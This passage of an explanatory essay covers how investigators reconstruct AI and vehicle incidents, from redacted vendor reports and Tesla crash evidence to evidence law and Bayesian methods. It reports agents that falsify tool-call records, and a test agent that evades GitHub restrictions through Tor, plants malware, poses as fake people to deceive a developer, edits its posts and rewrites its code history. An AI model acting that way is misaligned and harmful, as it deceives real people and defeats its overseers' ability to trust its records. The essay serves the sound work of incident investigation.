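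OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

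The investigators, METR and Redwood, could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test why the model had acted by using resampling, a method Anthropic used with Mythos 5.

Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen the dates, could edit the report and could decline to invite the investigators back. It also got credit for openness without facing the scrutiny of an outside body with legal powers. Several critics praised the investigators' work and directed their complaints at the company.

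METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. METR could not compel companies to give it access, so its realistic alternative was probably to have none.

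OpenAI also gave the investigators more access than it had first offered. The original plan was for two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had chosen the data, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it supplied the much larger set of transcripts. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The extra transcripts revealed the falsified tool-call records, an embarrassing finding that OpenAI could have avoided by keeping to the original two days. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing. This fits METR's argument that cooperation leads to further access.

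Readers can account for the terms by treating the report's findings differently from its omissions. OpenAI's power to edit the report gives little reason to doubt the finding about falsified records, because OpenAI had no reason to welcome it. The report doesn't discuss whether training was to blame, but this is no evidence that it wasn't, since METR would have left the question out either way.

### How much a missing record should count

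A missing record has a likelihood ratio like any other piece of evidence. Suppose that records go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a damaged antenna or a failed search, with probability *m*. Suppose also that a vendor at fault suppresses a surviving record with probability *s*, and a vendor not at fault never does. Then:

P(missing if at fault) = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

P(missing if not at fault) = *m*

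likelihood ratio = 1 + *s*(1 − *m*) / *m*

The table shows the result if a vendor at fault suppresses one surviving record in five, and the investigator began with a one-in-three suspicion that the vendor was at fault:

| Records lost for ordinary reasons | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fault after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8 | 91% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 38% |

A missing file can therefore be strong evidence against the vendor or almost no evidence, depending on how often such files disappear anyway. An investigator can estimate that rate by checking how many similar incidents left the vendor without a record. Those incidents have to be similar in severity, because a violent crash is more likely both to destroy the equipment and to lead to a lawsuit.

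A vendor with nothing to hide about the incident may still suppress a record, perhaps to protect a trade secret or avoid embarrassment over something else. If it did so with 5% of surviving records, the ratio in the second row would fall from 4.8 to about 2.5.

In its defence, Tesla told the court that it had lost track of the snapshot in unusual circumstances it had never encountered before, and Smith called the episode a "perfect storm". If that is right, ordinary loss is very rare, which under the formula makes a missing file more suspicious. Tesla could have answered this by showing exactly which step had failed and reproducing the failure, which would have made an innocent explanation much more probable.

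### What American courts may infer

*To Have and to Hold* (2023), a paper from the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, traces the American duty to preserve evidence to the English case Armory v. Delamirie (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

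For electronic records, US federal courts now follow a more cautious rule. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies only if a party had a duty to preserve information for a lawsuit and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and if the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order only what is necessary to cure the harm. It may impose harsher measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada lists these measures in *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023): the court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case.

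The rule's drafters reasoned that a careless party may lose evidence that would have helped it as easily as evidence that would have hurt it. In the formula, carelessness contributes to *m*, which is the same whether or not the vendor was at fault, and only deliberate suppression raises the ratio above 1. The reasoning is sound if the court knows that the loss was careless, but an investigator usually does not know and has to allow for both carelessness and suppression.

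Proving intent is difficult. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc.*, the same Nevada court found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff, but did not find that the company intended to deprive him of the information. A plaintiff who does prove intent need not separately prove harm. The law firm Sidley explains in its summary of a 2021 New York case that the intent itself suggests the loss hurt the other side.

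Bloom did not decide the Benavides dispute under Rule 37(e). The plaintiffs had recovered the snapshot, so nothing was permanently lost, and they asked for penalties under Rule 37(b), which deals with disobeying court orders. Recovering the file therefore weakened their case for penalties against Tesla.

### The European Union's new presumptions

EU Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability rules, makes intent less important. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

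A person seeking compensation first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help someone who receives gigabytes of files in a format only the vendor can read.

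If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer meant to hide anything. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

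Another presumption applies when a product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm, even after disclosure. If the claimant shows that the element that is too hard to prove is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The duty covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so courts will have to decide what happens when a company says it has searched and found nothing. If the directive had applied in Benavides, Tesla could have argued that it had not refused to disclose a file it did not know it had. The plaintiffs could have replied that the file was on Tesla's servers the whole time.

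The directive also leaves out many AI incidents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data not used for professional purposes. As a company, Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI, and an unreleased research model is also not a product on the market.

### Using the vendor's knowledge without giving it control

The NTSB has long needed help from the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites manufacturers, operators and others with technical knowledge to join the fact-finding. They can send engineers but not lawyers or insurers. They may propose conclusions, but the NTSB alone writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. They also agree not to release information from the investigation without the NTSB's permission, which stops a company from publishing only the facts that suit it.

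Under this system, a party that expects lawsuits may steer the engineers towards some facts and away from others. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a report by the policy research institute RAND, warned about this conflict of interest in air crash investigations and recommended that the NTSB make more use of outside experts.

Tesla was a party to the investigation of the Mountain View crash until April 2018, when the NTSB removed it for releasing information, including the statement about Huang's earlier warnings, before investigators had checked it. Tesla maintained that it had chosen to leave because the agreement would have kept it from telling the public about Autopilot's safety. Removal penalized Tesla by ending its role in the fact-finding, but it also hurt the investigators, who, as Fortune (2018) noted, needed Tesla to read its cars' data. The NTSB could still subpoena the data, but that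 would not ensure that Tesla's engineers were helpful.

METR had no subpoena to fall back on. On 28 July 2026, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for investigating serious misbehaviour by AI agents. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access they would need, which was considerably more than METR then received:

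| Access in METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searches |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

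For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants developers to remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The August report fits the description of a narrower investigation. OpenAI encrypted the main model and did not say it had deleted it, so a fuller investigation may still be possible if OpenAI agrees.

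## Physical traces and records kept by others

Investigators who cannot get what they need from a vendor can look for evidence that the vendor never held. A crash bends metal and injures people, a nearby camera may film it, and an AI agent that attacks a website leaves entries in that site's logs. This evidence is separate from the suspected system's own log, so whatever might have made that log false is unlikely to have also produced a matching dent or a matching entry on another company's server. Agreement between the log and the outside evidence therefore strongly supports both.

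Physical evidence can still mislead the people who interpret it, as it did after a Tesla crash in Spring, Texas.

### The empty driver's seat

At about 9:07 p.m. on 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S missed a curve on a residential road, hit a tree and burned. It had travelled about 550 feet from the home of its 59-year-old owner, who died along with a 69-year-old passenger. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the authorities found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back.

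The local constable, Mark Herman, said his investigators were "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat at the moment of impact. Loveday (2023) reports in *NTSB: Deadly Tesla Crash Caused By High Speed, Intoxication, No Autopilot* that they based this on the positions of the bodies. A relative also said he had seen one of the men move into the back as the car set off.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied within days that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reports that Tesla then told investors that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, "did not and could not engage" on that road. If Herman and Tesla were both right, neither a person nor Autosteer was steering the car.

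Musk's evidence was incomplete. The fire had destroyed the car's onboard storage, so his logs probably came from what the car had uploaded before the crash. The NTSB later found no use of Autopilot during the owner's time with the car, but that finding covered only the period up to the last upload on 17 April.

### Who was driving

Footage from the owner's home security camera shows him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2021. The footage does not show whether he stayed there. KTRK's *Tesla owner seen on video entering driver's seat before fiery crash* (2021) reported that police still insisted the seat had been empty.

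The car's event data recorder survived with fire damage. Electrek reports that the recorder's manufacturer helped the NTSB repair and read it. The driver's seat belt was fastened at impact, and the accelerator's movement during the last five seconds was consistent with a person pressing it. *Tesla Texas Crash in 2021 Caused By Model S Drunk Driver* gives the highest pedal reading as 98.8%. Someone can fasten a belt across an empty seat, and a heavy object can hold down a pedal, so neither reading alone proved that someone was in the driver's seat.

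The damaged steering wheel was harder to dismiss as evidence of a driver. The NTSB sent it to a materials laboratory, because heat can also distort a wheel. TFLcar's *NTSB Update On Fatal Texas Tesla Crash* reports that fire had caused some of the damage and an impact had caused the rest, as a driver's body would when thrown forward. In October 2021 the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied.

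The short drive is also evidence against an empty driver's seat. If the car accelerated steadily to its top speed of 67 mph over the 550 feet, the trip took about 11 seconds. A slower start would have added some time, but the owner would still have had to climb into the back very quickly, and the belt would have had to stay fastened and the pedal keep moving after he left the seat.

The NTSB's final report, in February 2023, concluded that the man found in the back seat had been driving and had moved there after the crash. The autopsy supports this. Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, reports that smoke inhalation contributed to his death, so he was still breathing after the fire started. Herman's team was right about where the bodies were but assumed the men had been in the same seats at impact.

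### Whether the software was driving

NTSB investigators took a similar Tesla to the same road. Autosteer would not switch on because the road had no lane lines. The result confirmed what Tesla had said and also applied to the period after the last upload.

In the tests, the cruise control switched on but took the car no faster than about 30 mph, and it accelerated more gently than the wrecked car had, according to the recorder. The NTSB concluded that the cruise control had been off during the crash, although The Drive had reported that Tesla confirmed it was on. The tests show only that the cruise control did not produce the recorded acceleration, because a driver can press the accelerator while it is on. Whether it was on makes little difference to the cause of the crash, since the accelerator pedal was almost fully down.

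Toxicology tests found that the driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.151 grams per decilitre, almost twice the Texas limit, and had taken two sedating antihistamines. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and a failure to control the car, due to impairment from the alcohol and antihistamines. The tests cannot show why he pressed the accelerator so hard on a 30 mph road.

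It is also unclear why he moved to the back. He may have been looking for a way out, but the NTSB could not determine whether anyone could have opened the doors by hand after the car lost power.

### An alert from network traffic

Investigators of software agents rarely have physical evidence, but an agent's actions can leave traces outside its transcript. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its July 2026 incident from one such trace.

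The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found its attack on the open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss software. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

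The alert showed that a machine was sending data by an unusual route. Staff needed the transcript to learn what the agent was doing and to whom. The transcript had shown the attack all along, but nobody had been checking it as the agent worked.

AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, because an attack over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert. The absence of other Tor alerts was therefore weak evidence that the other runs were harmless. AISI went on to review all 122 of them, a total of 212,840 messages. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI also began scanning about 40,000 older test samples.

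The transcripts also had a weakness, because they contained summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning written by a smaller model. According to The Record, the smaller model at one point seemed to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, before the summary resumed. Even if the summary left something out at that point, the agent's messages were still on GitHub.

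### What people on GitHub saw

Reuters (2026) found that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had warned the maintainer who refused the malicious code. Reuters interviewed him and checked his account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

Demir warned on the project's page that the proposed change contained hidden malware. The agent denied it and used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree that the code was clean. Demir began to doubt himself, then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it. Both checks supported him, and the maintainer rejected the change. Testing the code carried some risk. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that it briefly let the agent run commands inside the isolated environment.

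The GitHub messages are good evidence of what the accounts did, but they did not reveal who controlled the accounts. Demir thought he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him. The two accounts appeared to belong to two people, and the summary of the agent's reasoning shows that the agent timed their comments to seem independent.

The agent also has partial control over a record on another company's server. GitHub recorded when each message arrived and which account sent it, but the agent wrote the text, and after Demir's warning it edited earlier posts and rewrote the history of its code changes. An investigator who saw only the final page would have had a misleading record, which is why archived copies and emails matter. The date on a code change can also mislead, because it normally comes from the author's computer. GitHub's record of when the change arrived is more reliable.

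Several agents can also act through one account. Gooding describes a run in which an agent published the access key to its GitHub account. Agents in other runs found the key and took over the account. GitHub's records could tie all their actions to that account, but AISI needed the transcripts to work out which agent had done what.

The transcripts were also needed to explain why the agent targeted the developer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), his email address used a domain that the agent had seen in its test machine's records of internet lookups, and the agent wrongly inferred that infecting his project would get it into the simulated network. From GitHub alone, he would have looked like a deliberately chosen victim. It is harder to tell whether the agent understood that he was real, which AISI later tried to determine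 through replays.

Some facts were in neither set of records. The agent sent five file transfers under false names, two of them with malicious contents, and AISI could not establish whether the recipients had opened them. The recipients' computers or the transfer service might have had a record of this.

### Following a trail between companies

Several other kinds of company keep records that can help to trace an agent's actions:

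| Record | What it can attribute | What it cannot attribute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's logs | A request to a particular customer account, machine or access key | The request to an agent, an employee or an intruder using the same key |
| Payment records | A charge to an account, with the amount, time and recipient | The decision to buy, or the account holder's approval of it |
| Package registry's records | An uploaded file to an account, and downloads to internet addresses | The account to a real person, or a download to somebody who ran the code |
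| Victim's server logs | Changes and commands to a login and a source address | The address to whoever was really using it |

Download counts need particular care because many downloads are automatic. In AISI's incident, code from one agent ran automatically in at least 53 containers (isolated software environments) belonging to GitHub's tool for updating software packages.

Investigators often have to combine these records. Suppose a retailer's server records an intrusion at 14:00 from a cloud company's address. The cloud company can identify the customer who was renting that address at the time, payment records can show who paid, and the customer's transcripts may show which agent was running.

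The trail can break at any of these points. If the attacker used Tor, the address will belong to one of Tor's relays, and if the payment card was stolen, its owner had nothing to do with the attack. Clock errors can also mislead the investigator. If the retailer's clock is ten minutes fast, an intrusion logged at 14:00 happened at 13:50. If the cloud company then gave the address to a new customer at 13:55, the investigator will accuse the wrong customer.

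### The error range of a reconstruction

Physical reconstructions rely on models of how objects behave, and their results are only as exact as the measurements that go into them. Suppose a car brakes hard, locks its wheels and slides to a stop, leaving skid marks 100 feet long. Friction has absorbed all of the car's energy of motion, so:

½*mv*² = *μmgd*

*v* = √(2*μgd*)

Here *v* is the speed at the start of the marks, *d* is their length, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared) and *μ* measures how well the tyres grip the road. The car's mass, *m*, cancels. If *μ* is 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the speed is 67 feet per second, or about 46 mph.

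The investigator may know only that the grip was between 0.6 and 0.8. Skid marks also fade at the ends, so the length might be from 95 to 105 feet. The lowest values give a speed of 41 mph and the highest give 50 mph.

If the vendor's log records 44 mph, the marks are consistent with it, but they are equally consistent with 48 mph, so they cannot show whether the car broke a 45 mph limit. If the log records 35 mph, the marks would require a grip of about 0.4. That is more plausible on a wet road, so the investigator should check the weather before concluding that the log is wrong.

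Most of the uncertainty comes from the tires' grip on the road. Even if the investigator knew the exact length of the skid marks, the estimated speed would range from 42 to 49 mph. Skidding a similar car at the scene would improve the estimate more than measuring the marks again.

The range does not cover mistakes in the model. If the car was still moving at 20 mph when it hit a wall at the end of the marks, the collision absorbed energy that the formula leaves out. Including that energy raises the central estimate from 46 to 50 mph (√(46² + 20²)). An investigator could detect this error from the crushed bumper, but not by measuring the marks more carefully.

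### Records that share a source

Records from different devices can contain the same error. Suppose the car's driving log and its event data recorder both take their speed from sensors on the wheels. When the wheels lock, both may show the car slowing much faster than it is. The two records would then count as one piece of evidence, and the skid marks would be a better check because they do not depend on the sensors. The notes to a crash recorder's data published by NHTSA likewise include an instruction to use the data with other physical evidence.

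The tests in Spring also depended on Tesla's software, which the test car ran. If its version differed from the one in the wrecked car, Autosteer might have behaved differently. The missing lane lines and the bent steering wheel did not depend on the software.

Two servers can agree on the wrong time if they set their clocks from the same faulty source. An investigator can check their timestamps against a third record, such as the arrival time of an email at another company, provided that company uses a different time source.

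A vendor's records are still its own when an outsider reviews them. OpenAI worked with advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its understanding of the Hugging Face attack. An adviser can catch errors in how a company reads its logs, but needs some other record to discover an action that the logs didn't record.

Published accounts of an incident can share a source as well. The Record, SC Media and Gooding all describe the fake GitHub accounts, but they all drew on AISI's technical report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Reuters adds more, because Demir's emails and the archived messages existed before AISI wrote its report.

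## Combining conflicting sources with probability

An investigator may find that the operator denies giving an order, the vendor blames the operator and the log fits either account. If the sources are independent, the investigator can combine them by working out a likelihood ratio for each and multiplying the ratios. This is better than counting how many sources favour each account, which would give a careless witness as much weight as a reliable record. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the ratios and checking that the sources are independent.

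### How much one doubtful source is worth

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, propose a simple model of a source that may be unreliable. With probability *r*, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise it says yes with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. If the source says yes, then:

likelihood ratio = (*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

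Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a vendor will report what it knows. The vendor announces that its agent was not at fault. If an unreliable vendor would always say this, the statement is only twice as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false. Now suppose the vendor admits fault instead, and that an unreliable vendor would do so only 5% of the time, whether or not its agent was at fault. The admission is then 21 times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false. The vendor is equally reliable in both cases, so a single grade such as "usually reliable" cannot show how strong the evidence from each statement is.

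A statement also changes how much the investigator should trust its source. If she initially gave even odds that the agent was at fault, a denial from the vendor would lower the probability that the vendor is reliable from 50% to 33%, while an admission would raise it to 91%.

Bovens and Hartmann also asked whether it is better to get a second report from the same source or from a new one. A new source usually seems preferable, but they found exceptions. In one example, *r* and *a* are both 0.2, and the sources report on a sign that is present 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, two positive reports from one instrument raise its probability to 80%, while one positive report from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports, so getting both is evidence that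 the instrument works.

This result holds only if an unreliable source's answers are independent of each other. A vendor that has lied will usually repeat the lie, so its second statement adds almost no evidence.

Additional positive reports can even weaken a case. Suppose a monitoring tool looks for two signs of sabotage, each of which appears in 30% of sabotage cases and 5% of innocent ones. The tool has a 50% chance of being faulty, and a faulty tool raises each alarm 90% of the time, whether or not there was sabotage. One alarm gives a likelihood ratio of 1.26 in favor of sabotage, but two alarms together give only 1.11, because a working tool would seldom raise both and the pair therefore suggests that the tool is faulty.

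When sources contradict each other, the majority is not always right. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives a formula for combining any mixture of positive and negative reports from similar, independent sources. Suppose four people independently check a log for tampering. Each would notice half of all tampering and would wrongly suspect 5% of sound logs. A report of tampering is therefore 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times as likely if the log was tampered with as if it was sound. For a report of no tampering, the same ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. If one person reports tampering and three do not, the combined ratio is 10 × 0.53³, or about 1.5. The evidence still slightly favours tampering because these checkers miss tampering far more often than they wrongly suspect it.

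### Four sources and a deleted database

An invented case shows how to combine sources of different kinds. A company's database has disappeared. The company's AI agent may have deleted it unprompted, the operator may have ordered the deletion, or an intruder may have been responsible. The investigator has four pieces of evidence:

- The operator denies giving the order.
- The agent's transcript, which breaks off a minute before the deletion, contains no order to delete anything.
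- The vendor blames the operator.
- The cloud company's log shows the command coming from the agent's machine while no person was logged in.

For each piece, she estimates how probable it would be under each hypothesis:

| | Agent acted unprompted | Operator ordered it | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Operator's denial | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Transcript without an order | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
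| Vendor blaming the operator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cloud log | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Product of the column | 0.1283 | 0.0043 | 0.0033 |
| Final probability | 94% | 3% | 2% |

She multiplies the numbers in each column and divides each product by the sum of all three. (The final probabilities do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The operator's denial is weak evidence that the agent acted unprompted, because many guilty operators would also deny giving the order. The vendor's accusation counts slightly against the operator, but the vendor might well have made it even if the operator were innocent. The transcript matters most, since it is nine times as probable if the agent acted unprompted as if the operator gave the order.

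The investigator then learns that the operator had permission to edit the transcript. She raises the probability that the transcript would show no order to 0.5 if he ordered the deletion and to 0.8 if there was an intruder. The final probabilities become 83% for the agent, 14% for the operator and 2% for the intruder.

The cloud log is now more important, because the operator could not have changed it. Without it, the agent's probability would be only 59%.

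This calculation treats the operator's denial and the clean transcript as independent, but they are linked if he is guilty, because an operator who intends to lie also has a reason to edit the transcript. Suppose a guilty operator who denies the order leaves a clean transcript 75% of the time, and one who confesses does so 12.5% of the time. The overall rate for a guilty operator is still 50% (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125), but the probability that he both denies the order and leaves a clean transcript rises from 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) to 0.45 (0.6 × 0.75). The probability that the operator is guilty therefore rises from 14% to 20%, and the agent's falls to 78%.

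### When sources share a mistake

If three analysts read the same log entry and all report that the agent sent a command, the investigator should count the entry once.

Several separate checks on one log are worth more than that, because they use different entries. But the whole log might be wrong. Suppose this happens with probability *f*, and that a bad log always supports the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that every check supports it is then at least *f*. If the claim is true, that probability cannot exceed 1. So however many checks agree:

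likelihood ratio ≤ 1/*f*

With a 2% chance of a bad log, the ratio can never exceed 50. The table shows what happens if each check on a sound log supports a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 9% of the time:

| Checks that all support the claim | Ratio if the log cannot be bad | Ratio with a 2% chance of a bad log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 29 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 30 |
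| 10 | 10 billion | 18 |

After three checks, further agreement weakens the evidence. Even if the claim is true, ten checks on a sound log would all support it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), whereas a bad log always produces full agreement, so ten agreeing checks suggest that something is wrong with the log. A second log that fails independently, also 2% of the time, would raise the ceiling from 50 to 2,500 and help much more than an eleventh check on the first.

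Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in police line-ups. They used error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from 50%, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

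The same paper describes a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict. The court had 23 members for ordinary capital cases. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above chance.

Unanimity is suspicious only when sources would often disagree even if nothing were wrong with them. Two intact copies of a file should match exactly, so a match is no sign of a fault. The rate of systematic failure is also hard to know. Gunn and colleagues assumed 1% for the line-ups and suspected the true figure was higher.

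Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when they agree on something unlikely. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two users, each with a 50% chance of being reliable, separately name the same folder as the one an agent deleted. An unreliable user picks a folder at random. With two equally likely folders, their agreement makes the answer 90% probable. With 100, it makes the answer 99% probable, even though that folder had only a 1% chance beforehand, because two people guessing would almost never choose the same folder. This reasoning fails if one user heard about the folder from the other.

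### Drawing the dependences as a network

A Bayesian network is a diagram that keeps track of who could have influenced whom when a case has dozens of pieces of evidence. Each circle, or node, represents something uncertain, such as whether the operator gave the order. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second, and following the arrows must never lead back to the node you started from. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

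For the deleted database, arrows would run from "who caused the deletion" to each of the four pieces of evidence. The investigator could then add a node for "the operator is hiding something", with arrows to his denial and to the transcript. These two arrows would represent the dependence that raised the probability that the operator caused the deletion to 20%.

The diagram also reduces the number of probabilities the investigator has to estimate. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, the four nodes are the hypothesis, a sign that it predicts, the reliability of the source and the source's report. Each node has a yes-or-no value, so there are 16 possible combinations, but the network needs only eight probabilities. The model fixes three of these at 0 or 1 or sets them equal to another. Fewer probabilities are needed because missing arrows represent independence. Once the investigator knows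 the values of the nodes that point to a given node, learning about other nodes that are not downstream of it doesn't change its probability. She can then find the probability of any complete combination by multiplying the matching entries from each node's table.

*A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) recommends Bayesian networks for legal arguments because they show how variables depend on each other and recalculate every probability when new evidence arrives. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) applies the approach to a real murder case.

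Opposing parties may disagree about the diagram. The vendor might insist that nobody could have edited the transcript, while the operator's employer says that anyone on the team could have. In *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (2019), Neil, Fenton and colleagues point out that a single network assumes the two stories are compatible. They propose keeping a separate network for each story, comparing how well each accounts for the evidence and averaging the results.

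In the deleted-database case, the investigator could build one network in which the transcript is secure and another in which the operator could have edited it. Summing the column products gives the evidence a total probability of 0.136 in the first network and 0.154 in the second. If she thought the networks equally likely at the start, she would now give them weights of 47% and 53%, and the weighted average probability that the agent acted unprompted would be 89%. The evidence barely favours either network, so she would do better to find out who had permission to edit the transcript than to refine the average.

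### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Dempster-Shafer theory, which grew out of work by Arthur Dempster in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer in the 1970s, is an alternative that lets an investigator leave some probability uncommitted. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a witness knows what happened, and she can't tell what the witness would say if they didn't know. She assigns 0.6 to the witness's claim and 0.4 to "anything is possible". In Haenni and Hartmann's terms, the claim has a support of 60% and a possibility of 100%. The difference between these two figures is a measure of her ignorance.

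To combine two sources with Dempster's rule, an investigator multiplies each number from one source by each number from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities both allow. She discards the products of contradictory pairs and scales up the rest until they total 1.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to that last step. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through a version of this example in which 99.99% of the combined probability falls on contradictory pairs of diagnoses. The remaining 0.01% all falls on the tumour, so scaling it up to 100% makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

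The same thing could happen in an AI case. If the operator's expert were nearly sure that the agent was to blame, the vendor's expert were nearly sure that the operator was, and each saw a 1% chance that an intruder was, combining their opinions with the rule would put the blame on the intruder.

*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) calls the scaling step "open to question" and proposes a test for whether two sources can be combined. The two doctors' opinions fail this test because the first doctor allows meningitis, which is incompatible with every diagnosis the second allows.

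In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han designed an electrical circuit to represent the two doctors. Each doctor was a branch that sent current through three lights, one for each diagnosis, in proportion to his opinion, which in this version was 0.9 for his preferred diagnosis and 0.1 for the tumour. With both branches on, meningitis and concussion each received about 45% of the current and the tumour about 10%. They concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents in this circuit add up, so the result was bound to be close to an average and does not show that averaging is the right way to combine evidence.

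The most convincing reply is that the inputs are at fault. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for such calculations, credits this reply to a 2005 paper by Haenni. Each doctor gave one disease a probability of exactly zero, so no evidence could change his mind about it. Bayes' rule has the same problem. Multiplying the doctors' numbers as likelihoods would eliminate meningitis and concussion because of the zeros, and leave only the tumour.

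The remedy is to allow for the possibility that a source is wrong. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes discounting each source for unreliability before combining them. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being uninformative, 10% of his probability goes to "anything is possible". Dempster's rule then gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to the tumour and 5% to "anything is possible". An investigator should be wary of zero probabilities whichever theory she uses, and treat extreme conflict between two experts as a sign that at least one of them is unreliable.

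### Objections to putting numbers on evidence

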